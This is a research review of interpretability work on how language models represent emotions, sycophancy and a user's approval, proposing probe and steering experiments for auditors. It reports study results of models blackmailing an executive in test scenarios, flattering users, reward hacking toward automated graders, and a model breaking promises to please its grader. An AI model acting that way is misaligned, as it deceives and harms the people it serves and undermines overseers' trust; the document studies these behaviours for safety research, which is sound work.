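The vectors represent whichever emotion matters for the next few words, and don't store a person's emotions between mentions. In eight prompts where the user and the assistant should feel differently, readings at the end of the user's message were only weakly correlated (0.11) with readings just before the reply began. Anthropic explains that when Claude writes a story, the vectors represent the character's emotions for a while and may return to representing Claude's own when the story ends.

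Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a more lasting record of a character's feelings. They wrote dialogues with a preamble describing what one character feels, and trained a probe to identify that emotion, out of 15, from the model's activations during the character's turns. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

| What the character does | Probe's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shows the emotion naturally | 71% |
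| Hides it | 76% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 39% |
| Writes a story | 76% |
| Discusses other people | 83% |

The probe in the second row may not detect concealed feelings, which is what an auditor would want it to do. When the researchers ran it on ordinary documents, the readings were very low and the top-scoring passages had little discernible emotion. They suspect that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues. The accuracies give some support to this, because a lasting record of a feeling should be about as easy to read on a neutral topic as on any other, yet accuracy there was roughly half what it was elsewhere. The preamble also described the emotion, so the probe could have been picking up traces of that description, which an auditor watching real people wouldn't have.

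They did find a separate representation of what they call deflected emotion, as when a character stays outwardly calm in a situation that would normally make him angry. This representation could help distinguish the approval a person feels from the approval they express.

The search may have failed because of how transformers work, in which case the result might not apply to a brain-like AI. Most language models, including Claude, are transformers, networks that can look back at their activations for earlier tokens. If a transformer can look up Ana's annoyance when her name reappears, it doesn't have to keep that information active in between. Brains can't look back this way and rely on ongoing activity to hold a state, so an AI built like a brain might well have the lasting record that Claude seems to lack. An auditor of a transformer has to choose when to look, because Ana's feelings may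 be readable only when the model is about to use them.

### Pushing on the vectors

Readings alone don't show that Claude uses these representations, so the researchers also tested whether changing them would change its behavior. In one experiment, Claude chose between two activities at a time from a list of 64, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. The activities it preferred tended to produce higher readings for "blissful" and lower ones for "hostile". Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

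The sycophancy experiments are closer to our subject, since a sycophantic AI tells people what they want to hear. In one test prompt, a user believes that their paintings predict the future. Claude normally answers politely that people notice coincidences and forget the misses. When the researchers added the "loving" vector, at a tenth of the typical activation size, Claude suggested that the user might have extraordinary intuition and called the paintings a gift. When they subtracted the vector, Claude rejected the idea more bluntly than usual.

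Across the whole test, adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic. Subtracting them made it less sycophantic but harsher. Adding "angry", "afraid" or "desperate" made it harsher, with mixed effects on sycophancy.

Other effects were larger. In a test scenario, an early version of the model blackmailed an executive in 22% of trials. The rate rose to 72% when the researchers added a little of the "desperate" vector and fell to 0% when they added some of the "calm" vector instead.

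The vectors strongly affect Claude's behavior, roughly as the emotions would affect a person's. But in these experiments they act as the assistant's own emotions. Making the assistant more loving shows that its warmth affects how much it agrees with the user, but doesn't show what feelings it attributes to the user. To test whether the model uses its representation of Ana's feelings, researchers would have to add "pleased" along the other party's direction during the assistant's turn and check whether the model then predicts that she will thank it.

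### The same search in other models

Anthropic's study covers one model that outsiders can't inspect, so several groups have repeated parts of it on open models, and the valence axis has replicated well. Hollowell generated a new set of 205,200 stories and ran them through a version of Gemma 2 27B trained only to predict text, not to act as an assistant. That makes it a good test of whether a concept of other people's feelings can arise just from predicting people. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) used two smaller models, and *Gemotions*, a self-published replication, used Gemma 4 31B.

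| Model | Replication | Variance on the first axis | Correlation with human valence ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Hollowell | 27% | 0.72 |
| Apertus-8B | van der Ben and colleagues | – | 0.76 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | van der Ben and colleagues | – | 0.83 |
| Gemma 4 31B | *Gemotions* | 32–39% | – |

The two figures from van der Ben and colleagues are the best over all layers, so they slightly overstate the result. The results for arousal were weaker. In Gemma 2, arousal appeared as a separate axis only with the full list of emotions. In the smaller models, whether it appeared depended on which model had written the stories. In Gemma 4 31B, the second axis instead separated hostile emotions from tranquil ones.

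An auditor would still have to find the valence axis separately in each model, and probably in each layer. In Apertus-8B it is absent from the first half of the network, while in Gemma-4-E4B it is strongest in the first half and then fades. Even where the correlation with human ratings was high, the direction often changed from one layer to the next. Some of this variation may be noise, since van der Ben and colleagues used only nine stories per emotion.

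Fine distinctions between emotions may also be less reliable than the geometry suggests. Hollowell ran the Gemma 2 vectors over 47,274 ordinary documents and found the token with the highest reading for each emotion. For 90 of the 171 emotions, that token was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a word like "the". The vectors do find emotional text, since the surrounding passages usually matched the emotion and random directions did worse. But eight of the ten vectors in the joy family peaked on the same token. An auditor could use them to find a passage where someone is happy, but might struggle to tell whether that person is delighted or just cheerful.

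For 36 emotions, the top token was a digit in a placeholder for a person's name, such as "NAME_1". Many of these emotions are social, including gratitude, humiliation and outrage. This could be an accident of how the dataset hides names, or it could reflect a 2023 finding by Tigges and colleagues that language models partly summarise a text's sentiment at uninformative places such as punctuation and names. Hollowell leaves both possibilities open.

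Results from steering carry over much less well. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated the preference experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Reading worked about as well as it had in Claude, with 139 of the 171 vectors showing a noticeable correlation with the model's preferences. But steering had the opposite effect. The more strongly an emotion was associated with activities the model liked, the more adding its vector lowered those activities' scores. The correlation was −0.96, compared with 0.85 in Claude.

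Hong attributes the reversal to positive emotions making Llama reject unsafe activities so firmly that the average score falls. The reversal is small, since average scores moved by at most five points, compared with hundreds in Claude, and Hong steered at only one layer. Even so, a direction that appears to represent the same thing in two models may affect their behavior differently.

*Gemotions* repeated the blackmail test and found blackmail rates of 89% with "desperate" added, 86% with no steering and 82% with "calm" added. The order is as expected, but with 100 trials each, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

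*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of removing emotion vectors instead of adding them. Two small Qwen models from Alibaba classified tweets as positive or negative. A probe given only the readings along eight emotion directions classified about 90% of the tweets correctly. Removing those directions from the activations reduced the models' accuracy by only 1 to 2 percentage points more than removing a comparable amount along random directions. On sentences from film reviews, the extra loss was under one point and could have been chance. The models can therefore mostly do the task without the emotion readings, even though those readings contain nearly all the information it requires.

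### Emotional meaning or emotion words

A vector that responds to "I was devastated" may be responding to grief or to the word "devastated". Many studies before Anthropic's used sentences like that one. If their results depended on the words, an auditor could end up detecting the vocabulary of approval, which a flatterer also uses.

Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, tested this with 96 short scenes that contain no emotion words. One describes a table set for two, with one plate untouched and a small urn beside a man's photograph. There were 12 scenes for each of eight emotions, spread over three topics so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognising a topic such as bereavement instead of an emotion such as grief. Keeman compared these scenes with ordinary sentences full of emotion words, in six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

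In all six models, probes scored essentially every emotional scene above every neutral one. To check whether the probe was just detecting vivid writing, Keeman then wrote 24 neutral scenes with as much sensory detail as the emotional ones. The probe gave these an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the emotional scenes.

Telling which of the eight emotions a scene conveyed was somewhat harder. When the scenes contained no emotion words, Keeman's separation score, on which 1 is perfect, fell from about 1.00 to between 0.93 and 0.95 in the smallest models and to about 0.98 or 0.99 in the larger ones. So these models don't only detect emotion words. The words do help to identify the emotion, though, and an auditor needs to know which emotion it is, because Ana is emotional whether she is pleased or annoyed.

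Keeman also found that probes trained on the scenes worked better on ordinary emotional sentences than probes trained on those sentences worked on the scenes, so an auditor should train hers on stories without giveaway words like "pleased" and "great". In four of the six models, texts clustered more by whether they contained emotion words than by which emotion they expressed. Stated grief and implied grief can therefore have fairly different representations even when one probe recognises both, which counts against calling the concept unified in those models.

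Keeman also copied activations from sentences with emotion words into the models' processing of scenes without such words, and concluded that this transfers a signal that something emotional is happening but not which emotion it is. That conclusion is hard to assess because it assumes the models then named the scene's own emotion correctly. Elsewhere, Keeman defines success as a shift towards the emotion of the copied sentence, which would mean the specific emotion did transfer.

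The main weakness is that Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote all the scenes and no independent panel checked them, so a probe may have partly learned one writer's idea of grief. Anthropic's stories have a similar problem because Claude wrote them, but Hollowell's result shows that Claude's idea of an emotion at least carries over to a model from another company.

### "This person feels good about me", piece by piece

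Researchers have stronger evidence for where models represent "feels good" than for any other part of the phrase. Several unrelated models represent it on a scale, and those tested on text without emotion words could still identify feelings from the situation described.

Researchers have partly located how Claude represents a particular person's feelings. Claude has separate directions for the speaker's emotions and the other party's, and it can look up the right emotion when a text mentions someone again. Both results come from cases with two people. If Ana and her boss are both talking to the AI, there are two other parties, and the results don't show whether their feelings would share a direction. If they do, the auditor would have to use the moment of lookup to tell whose approval she is reading.

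Emotion vectors don't capture what a feeling is about, partly because of the standard method for finding them. Each vector in Anthropic's study is an average over 1,200 stories on 100 topics, and averaging removes details such as whom a character was grateful to and for what. Hollowell acknowledges that such a vector doesn't specify which character has the feeling or whom it is directed at. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that this information may lie in combinations of several directions, or in what the network stores and retrieves later. A search for one vector per emotion would miss both.

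No known study isolates feelings directed at the AI itself. Anthropic's researchers used prompts that contain such feelings, including one in which a user complains that the assistant's last answer was useless and wasted their time, and another in which a user calls it the wisest AI they have ever met. But they were studying how the assistant reacts. After the praise, for example, readings for "jubilant" and "ecstatic" were lower in the finished model than in the version before its training as an assistant. The researchers didn't compare the complaint with a matching one about something else, so the results can't distinguish annoyance with the AI from annoyance in general.

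Work on speech has the same gap. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) tested eight models that take spoken input on mildly frustrated voices. In the two models whose activations the researchers could inspect, the frustration was detectable inside the network but became harder to detect closer to the answer. None of the eight models' answers identified the frustration unless the words expressed it too. This is discouraging for efforts to find felt approval, because tone of voice is one of the few signs of feeling that people don't fully control. A frustrated voice also doesn't reveal whether the speaker is frustrated with the AI or with something else.

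A first test of whether the model represents a feeling as aimed at the AI would need only short messages. One user says she wasted her morning on the AI's report, and another says she wasted it on a delayed train. The average difference in activations between the two kinds of message, measured as the AI begins its reply, is a candidate direction for feelings aimed at the AI. If it also separates a user who loved the report from one who loved the train ride, it isn't specific to annoyance. The auditor would then try it on a user who says only that she read the report. If the direction responds just as strongly, it detects only that someone is talking about the AI's work.

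A direction that passed would still need to be checked on a user who is pleased about something else while mentioning the model's work. If she writes that she is thrilled about her new job and that she has read the report, the model could represent both "she is pleased" and "she is talking about my work", although she hasn't said what she thinks of the report.

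## Testing whether approval is one representation or several

Suppose an auditor has written hundreds of stories like Ana's and trained a working probe for each sense of approval: felt, expressed, judged, considered and recorded. The five probes may all read a single representation, or each may read a different one. A reward attached to a single representation can't favour Ana's feelings over her compliments, but if there are five, the auditor has to find out which one the reward has attached to.

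She can test for unity in four steps:

1. Find a direction for each form of approval, usually from a difference between average activations.
2. Measure the angles between the directions.
3. Push the model along one direction and see whether only the matching behaviour changes.
4. Repeat all of this with new topics, people and conversations.

Researchers usually report the angle between two directions as its cosine, which is $v \cdot w$ when the directions $v$ and $w$ have length one. A cosine of 1 means the directions point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. In a space of 5,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so even 0.2 indicates some overlap.

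Two probes can measure the same thing even when the cosine between their directions is small. Suppose two of the numbers in the activations always rise and fall together. A probe that reads only the first is at right angles to a probe that reads only the second, but their scores also rise and fall together. A large cosine can mislead too, because both sets of examples might share an irrelevant feature, such as emphatic language. The auditor therefore also has to change the activations along these directions and test the directions in new settings.

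### Agreement, false agreement and praise

The studies closest to this test concern sycophancy. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, asked whether a model that flatters its users and a model that agrees with their mistakes are doing the same thing. If the user claims $c$, the model answers $y$ and the correct answer is $y^*$, their definitions are:

- Genuine agreement: $y = c$, and the claim is correct ($c = y^*$).
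- Sycophantic agreement: $y = c$, but the claim is wrong ($c \neq y^*$).
- Sycophantic praise: the reply contains exaggerated praise of the user, whether or not the claim is correct.

If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model calls him brilliant and answers 5, the reply counts as both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise. The researchers used only questions that the model gets right when nobody offers an opinion, so that they wouldn't mistake ignorance for sycophancy. Their nine datasets cover simple arithmetic and facts such as which country a city is in. They independently varied whether the claim was correct and whether there was praise. They also included phrases that a method based on counting positive and negative words would misjudge, such as "perfectly adequate," which is lukewarm, and "terribly effective," which is high praise.

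In Qwen3-30B, the main model tested, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then partly rose again after layer 30. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern. The early layers seem to represent only that the reply agrees with the user, while later layers seem to distinguish true agreement from false.

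Steering also separated the three behaviours. The table gives the average change over all layers, in percentage points, when the researchers steered along each direction.

| Model | Direction | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
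| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The separation isn't complete. In Llama, pushing along the praise direction changed another behaviour by 7.9 points, a larger effect than the sycophantic-agreement direction had on sycophantic agreement.

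The separation was also less clean on harder material. On questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as what lies underneath Denver airport, pushing along the sycophantic direction changed sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as any other behaviour. For genuine agreement, the ratio was 2.9. On another benchmark, where a user presses a false belief over five turns, the sycophantic direction made the model give in about a quarter of a turn earlier, 13 times the effect of the genuine direction. But the two directions had similar effects on how often the model changed its position.

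The two kinds of agreement may have separated because they differ in whether the answer is true. A model that encodes the correct answer can represent a reply as false without any concept of flattery. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty and deception. They took the activations at the end of the sentence, after the reply had already called the user brilliant, so praise may have separated in the early layers because of its wording.

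Praise may itself be several concepts. A follow-up paper, *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes praise of the person ("You're brilliant"), the process ("You thought through this carefully") and the outcome ("That's a strong argument"). It also separates praise from sympathy, since "I understand why you feel that way" doesn't evaluate anything. Whether praise is excessive depends on who receives it. For example, a child who works out 5 + 5 deserves more praise than a mathematics professor who does the same. Two teachers with more than thirty years' experience agreed only moderately about which replies went too far, scoring 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An auditor who wants separate directions for deserved and excessive praise will therefore start with somewhat unreliable labels.

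### A stated opinion and a bare doubt

Angles between directions don't show which parts of a network produce a behaviour. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads responsible for this agreement. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a model has dozens in each layer.

They gave three models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, multiple-choice science questions. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly until the user wrote something like "I believe the answer is (B)", after which it switched to the user's wrong answer. Then they copied the output of one head at a time from the run without the opinion into the run with it, and measured how far the model returned to the correct answer. If $\Delta$ is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score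 for the user's answer, the recovery is

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}.$$

Suppose the correct answer leads by 4 without the opinion and trails by 2 with it. If copying one head's output cuts the deficit to 0.5, the recovery is 1.5 out of 6, or 25%.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the user's opinion began to affect the final token around layer 12, but the model didn't retrieve an answer until layer 17. A small set of early heads carried the opinion. Disabling a few of them removed most of the sycophancy and barely reduced accuracy on questions where the user gave no opinion. In the other two models, the opinion was spread over more heads.

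Chen and colleagues tested whether these heads represent the user's opinion or just copy a letter. They varied how the user expressed the opinion and compared the ten most influential early heads across the variations.

| How the user expresses the opinion | Correlation with the original heads' effects | Top ten heads in common |
|---|---|---|
| Names an answer to an open question, with no letters | 0.85 | 8 |
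| Rejects the model's answer and names another | 0.73 | 8 |
| Describes an answer without using its words | 0.86 | 8 |
| Rejects the model's answer and asks "Are you sure?" | 0.27 | 4 |

When the user only expressed doubt, a largely different set of heads was involved. Several strongly encoded the model's original correct answer, so Chen and colleagues think these heads suppress it.

The two rejections in the table open with the same sentence, "I don't think that's right." The user disapproves of the model's answer equally in both, and they differ only in whether he proposes another, so the results don't establish that the model represents disagreement and doubt separately. The opinion heads are also active when he states his view before the model has given an answer he could disapprove of. They seem to carry the answer he favours, not his disapproval. If the model does represent his disapproval,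 that representation could feed both sets of heads from somewhere earlier in the text, which this experiment didn't cover.

### Pleasing someone and knowing that she is pleased

Both studies examine a model's pleasing behaviour, but the auditor wants to find its representation of the user's approval, and either can occur without the other. A model could flatter everyone because training rewarded flattery, without any estimate of how each user will react. It could also represent exactly what would please Ana and still tell her that nobody wants her product.

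The sycophancy results are still somewhat relevant. They show that behaviours we put under one name can have separate representations, and that a "sycophancy" direction can work well while mixing several of them. Vennemeyer and colleagues point out that averaging activations over mixed examples gives a direction that overlaps with each behaviour in the mixture, so steering along it changes several behaviours at once. An auditor who averaged over warm feelings, compliments and high ratings could likewise get a convincing approval direction even if the model had no single concept of approval.

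The two studies don't show that the user's approval has several representations. No user in the agreement experiments expresses a feeling about the model, and the only praise is the model's praise of the user.

### When the persona changes

The best evidence on whether a representation of favouring something is stable comes from Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had a model choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and used its choices to score how much it favoured each task. Then they trained a probe to predict the scores from the activations at the end of the request. In Gemma-3-27B, the predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 for new tasks and 0.83 for tasks on topics the probe had never seen.

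The probe therefore measures the AI's own approval of a task, not Ana's approval of the AI. It is useful here because the researchers could change who was approving. They told Gemma to play other characters, including an evil one who enjoys suffering, and applied the same probe.

For the normal assistant, replies to harmful requests scored 4.52 lower along the direction than replies to harmless requests on the same subject, but for the evil character they scored 1.15 higher. A probe trained on a separate model that only encodes text didn't show this reversal, so the wording of the conversation probably doesn't explain it. The direction seems to represent what the speaker considers good. The reversal was clear only in Gemma's replies. In Qwen-3.5-122B, and when the researchers measured the user's message instead of the reply, the gap shrank but didn't change sign.

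A probe at layer 2 already reached a correlation of about 0.6, and accuracy peaked around layers 26 to 35. But the early and late directions are nearly at right angles, and probes from one end of the network work poorly at the other. The text encoder also predicted preferences fairly well, so the early signal may mostly reflect the topic of the task, and an auditor who finds "approval" in the first few layers should suspect this.

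Gilg and colleagues also trained a separate probe for each of seven characters. The average cosine between these probes was only 0.09, so the representation would have failed a test for unity based on angles alone. But every probe predicted every other character's preferences better than the similarity between the two characters' tastes would explain. The evil character's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, yet the assistant's probe, applied to the evil character's activations, predicted that character's preferences with a correlation of +0.24. Pushing along the assistant's direction also worked for the other characters, raising their chance of choosing a task from about 5% to 95%.

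Removing the direction altogether left 98 to 99% of the model's choices unchanged. The direction can control the choice but is rarely necessary for it, presumably because other directions carry the same information. The auditor may therefore find a real representation of approval and still miss most of the other places where the model encodes it.

All these characters came from prompts, which don't change the network's weights. When the researchers trained a sadistic character into Qwen's weights, transfer between it and the normal assistant fell to about zero in both directions. Transfer was better for milder characters trained into a small Llama model, where the assistant's probe still predicted the characters' preferences better than the similarity between their tastes and the assistant's did. A brain-like AI that keeps learning resembles the retrained models more than the prompted ones,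 so the auditor couldn't assume that a direction she found last month still works.

### When the conversation changes

A representation can also change its meaning without any retraining or instruction to play a part. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma-3-27B to tell true answers from false ones, using yes-or-no questions such as whether sound travels through a vacuum. For each question $q$ they took the probe's score $\phi$ for the true answer $a^+$ and subtracted its score for the false answer $a^-$, then added up the results:

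$$\text{margin} = \sum_q \left[\phi(q, a^+) - \phi(q, a^-)\right].$$

A positive margin means that the direction still separates truth from falsehood the right way round. A negative margin means that it has reversed.

Telling the model that it was "opposite day" and giving a couple of examples reversed both the factual direction and a direction for ethical and unethical answers. The probe might only have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, so the researchers retrained the factual probe with opposite-day examples included. It then had to identify the true answer even when the model was supposed to give the false one.

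Lampinen and colleagues then replayed a conversation in which an AI becomes more and more mystical about chakras and finally calls itself a god. The margin stayed positive on general science questions but reversed on questions about chakras, where the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 78% to zero. A conversation about whether the model is conscious had a similar effect on the probe, and when two copies argued about consciousness, the direction flipped back and forth as the model took each side. Stories that were plainly fiction had much less effect. They think the representations follow the role the model is playing and don't reflect a lasting change in what it believes.

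The effect was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version and nearly absent in a 4-billion one, so it may get worse as models improve. Steering was also unreliable. Pushing the model towards "yes" after the chakra conversation moved it towards "no", although the same kind of push worked normally after the conversation about consciousness. The study covers only a few conversations, most of them chosen to be extreme.

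In this study, the model's representations of facts stayed stable across roles when the facts were unrelated to the conversation. Whether Ana is pleased with the AI is highly relevant to their conversation, so the representation of her approval may shift with the AI's role, although it ought to stay the same because her opinion is a fact about her. After an hour of playing an indispensable adviser, a model might represent her curt replies as satisfaction. If a hardwired circuit read the same direction throughout, it would then reward the AI for annoying her. Language models may be especially prone to this because they learn to write for thousands of different characters. A brain-like AI with one continuous point of view might be more stable, though people also misjudge what others think of them.

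### Satisfaction, grades and graders

A more direct approach is to look for the user's satisfaction itself. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tried to detect dissatisfaction that users reported themselves, which is closer to what people feel than an outside reader's guess. Their measure was the share of a detector's alarms that are correct, averaged as the detector becomes less strict. In their English conversations, 17.8% of the labels were for dissatisfaction, so random guessing would score about 17.8%. Detectors that used what the users wrote scored up to 15 points higher.

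This modest result concerns the text of the conversation, not a model's activations. It suggests that users' words show only part of their dissatisfaction, so a language model that reads only those words has limited evidence of it. Comparing a message with the user's previous one seemed to help, so a sudden change in how Ana writes may be a better sign of dissatisfaction than any particular phrase.

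Work on graders comes closer to recorded and judged approval. A post on the forum LessWrong, *steering towards automated grading degrades alignment*, finds a direction by taking prompts that say a script will check the answer against the correct one and subtracting prompts that say a person will read and rate it. Steering Qwen3.6-27B towards the script made it more violent and more manipulative in tests, while steering it towards the human made it less of both.

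The two prompts differ in who evaluates the answer and in what earns a good mark. A commenter separated these with four kinds of prompt, combining a machine or human evaluator with a reward for correctness or for overall quality. The original direction had a cosine of 0.66 with the evaluator direction and 0.76 with the criterion direction. The commenter then removed the overlap between those two directions and steered the model with what remained of each. Reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task) responded more to the evaluator direction than to the criterion direction, while the murder rate in a fictional scenario responded to both. These were quick tests, and a random direction also shifted the murder rate a good deal, so the reward hacking result is more convincing.

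The researchers also separately compared prompts that mentioned a human grader and prompts that mentioned an automated one with prompts that didn't mention grading. The two resulting directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. This might mean that the model has a shared representation of being graded, or only that both kinds of prompt contained an extra sentence of instructions. Neither direction measures whether the model expects a good grade or a bad one, which would be the nearest equivalent of approval.

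In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what a model believed about its grader without mentioning the grader in the prompt. They trained two copies of the model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and the company's leadership prefers honesty. The other set swaps these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise.

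The test used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time after learning that the grader rewards honesty. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. On coding style, too, the model sided with the grader against users and developers more often as training went on. Its choices between other authorities changed comparatively little.

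This is behavioural evidence that the model distinguishes one party's approval from another's, since it couldn't favour the grader's preferences over its developers' if it had merged them. It also shows that training can make one party's approval affect its behaviour much more than another's.

### Several approvals, or one with several effects

A model with separate directions for praise and agreement may have several unconnected representations of approval, or it may have one estimate of how pleased the user is that influences several behaviours.

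Let $a$ be the model's estimate of how pleased Ana is. Later layers might use it to produce an amount of praise along a direction $p$ and an amount of agreement along a direction $g$, at right angles to $p$. Pushing along $p$ would then change only the praise, and removing $g$ would leave the praise intact. Vennemeyer and colleagues would have obtained much the same results in this model as in one where the two behaviours have nothing in common, because they changed $p$ and $g$ and not $a$. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to find and change a representation upstream of both directions.

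Some results favour a shared source. The two kinds of agreement start out together and separate later. The preference direction in Gemma affects the choice of tasks, but it also distinguishes true statements from false ones, and pushing along it raised the model's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. The emotion vectors of Sofroniew and colleagues include a general scale from bad feelings to good ones, which could be a shared component of how a model represents another person's approval.

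On the other hand, a model with only one number for Ana's approval couldn't correctly interpret a story in which she is annoyed but says "great work", and capable models handle such stories easily. The most likely arrangement is probably a shared representation of good or bad, plus separate representations of what Ana feels, says and concludes. An auditor could use this arrangement, but she couldn't base a reward on the shared representation and expect the reward to track Ana's feelings.

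### An experiment with Ana

The auditor can test this by writing versions of the story in which each of Ana's five reactions can go either way independently of the others, which makes 32 combinations. For each sense of approval, the auditor also needs a consequence that the story doesn't state, so that the model has to work it out rather than copy it from the text.

| Sense | What varies in the story | What the model has to predict |
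|---|---|---|
| Felt | Ana is pleased or annoyed with the AI | Whether she looks forward to using it tomorrow |
| Expressed | She says "great work" or "this is poor" | Whether a colleague who overhears thinks she is pleased |
| Judged | She finds the report correct or flawed | Whether she sends it to the board |
| Considered | The narrator reveals facts, unknown to Ana, that support or undermine the report | What she would conclude if someone showed her those facts |
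| Recorded | She gives five out of five or two | Whether the AI's average rating goes up |

The auditor finds the direction for felt approval by averaging the activations over the 16 combinations in which Ana is pleased and subtracting the average over the 16 in which she is annoyed. Compliments, verdicts and ratings are equally common in both halves, so they cancel out. The auditor finds the other four directions in the same way.

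Next she takes a story in which Ana is annoyed, pushes along the felt direction and checks all five predictions. If the senses have separate representations, only the prediction about tomorrow should change. If they share a source, a single push at some earlier layer should change all five, even though pushes at later layers change them one at a time. She therefore has to repeat the test at every layer, and at each point in the text where the model might look up Ana's feelings.

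The story must specify all five reactions. If it left out what Ana said, a model with entirely separate representations would still predict kinder words after the push, because pleased people tend to say kind things. The auditor could mistake this correct inference about Ana for evidence of a shared representation.

To test stability, she would run the same stories after a long conversation in which the AI has played a flatterer, and again after one in which it has played someone who enjoys annoying people. The readings of Ana's feelings should stay the same because nothing about Ana has changed, though the AI may well act on those feelings differently.

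The auditor would still need to know which sense the AI acts on, and she could test this using the design of Højmark and colleagues. She trains one copy of the model on documents in which Ana enjoys short reports but gives her highest ratings to long ones, and another copy on documents in which the reverse is true. Then she asks each copy for a report and measures its length. A copy that writes for the rating may still represent what Ana enjoys, so neither experiment can replace the other.

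## Ruling out results produced by the measuring tool

If the auditor runs the experiment with Ana and finds five directions, the model may have five representations of approval, or the auditor's method may have split one representation into five. A method can also make several representations look like one. Before counting representations, the auditor needs to know what each method tends to produce regardless of what the network contains.

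### Shortcuts and shuffled labels

A probe can use any difference that separates the labels. If the stories in which Ana approves happen to be longer, it can score well by detecting length. A linear probe on 5,000 activations can also fit almost any labelling of 1,000 stories, even one the auditor chose by tossing coins, because it has more weights than there are stories. A perfect score on the training stories from such a probe is therefore no evidence that the model represents approval.

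Testing on new stories catches a probe that memorised its labels, but not one that relies on a shortcut like length, which works on new stories too. To catch shortcuts, the auditor trains a second classifier only on surface features, such as length, topic and writer, and counts only the probe's accuracy beyond that classifier's. She also repeats the whole procedure with shuffled labels. Accuracy should then fall to chance, and if it doesn't, information is leaking from the training data into the test. Finally, she tests the probe on a topic or writer that she left out of training.

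*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied what a model does when its developer and its user give contradictory instructions about style or format. For example, the developer might ask for JSON, a data format, while the user asks for plain prose. Llama-3.1-8B followed the developer in only 10% of such conflicts. The researchers trained probes on the model's activations just before it replied, to predict whose instruction it would follow. The best probe had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two outcomes) of 0.97, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

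With shuffled labels the score fell to between 0.49 and 0.50. But a classifier that was given only which instructions were in conflict, who gave which, and what style each side wrote in reached 0.80, because Llama follows the developer far more often on some instructions than on others. Only the remaining 0.17 is evidence that the activations contain anything beyond a description of the prompt. The surface classifier added up the effect of each feature separately, so it couldn't learn that Llama follows the developer when the developer asks for prose but not when the developer asks for JSON. A classifier that could learn such combinations might have scored higher, which would make the remaining gap smaller than 0.17.

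### One distinction, three directions

Balp-Straffon and colleagues used three standard methods to find a direction that separates the two outcomes. All three worked, with best scores of 0.81, 0.92 and 0.97, but they found very different directions. The average cosines for the three pairs of directions, ignoring sign, were 0.02, 0.07 and 0.30.

Suppose approving stories differ from disapproving ones by an average of 4 units in one activation and 1 unit in another. The first activation also varies by about 10 units for unrelated reasons, and the second by only 0.5. Subtracting the averages gives a direction that lies mostly along the first activation and classifies 58% of stories correctly. A method that corrects for the unrelated variation gives a direction almost entirely along the second and classifies 85% correctly. The cosine between the two directions is 0.25, although both came from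 the same stories and labels. An auditor who used one method for felt approval and the other for judged approval could mistake this for a difference between the two senses.

The most accurate probe also may not give the direction that the model uses. The researchers trained one probe on each of four pairs of instructions and averaged the four directions. Steering along that average raised the rate at which Llama followed the developer from 13% to 53%. The direction that best separated the outcomes raised it only to 16%, and also caused refusals and repetition. Steering with another probe appeared to raise the rate to 28%, but 98% of the replies were repetition loops. An auditor who steers a model towards "Ana is pleased" therefore has to check that its output still makes sense before scoring it.

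### A conclusion that came from the test procedure

Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, withdraws the main evidence from an earlier version of the paper. Kirin asked whether one could predict from a small language model's activations which of two replies a person preferred. Such a preference is a form of recorded approval. The model is "looped" because it runs each token through the same layers four times.

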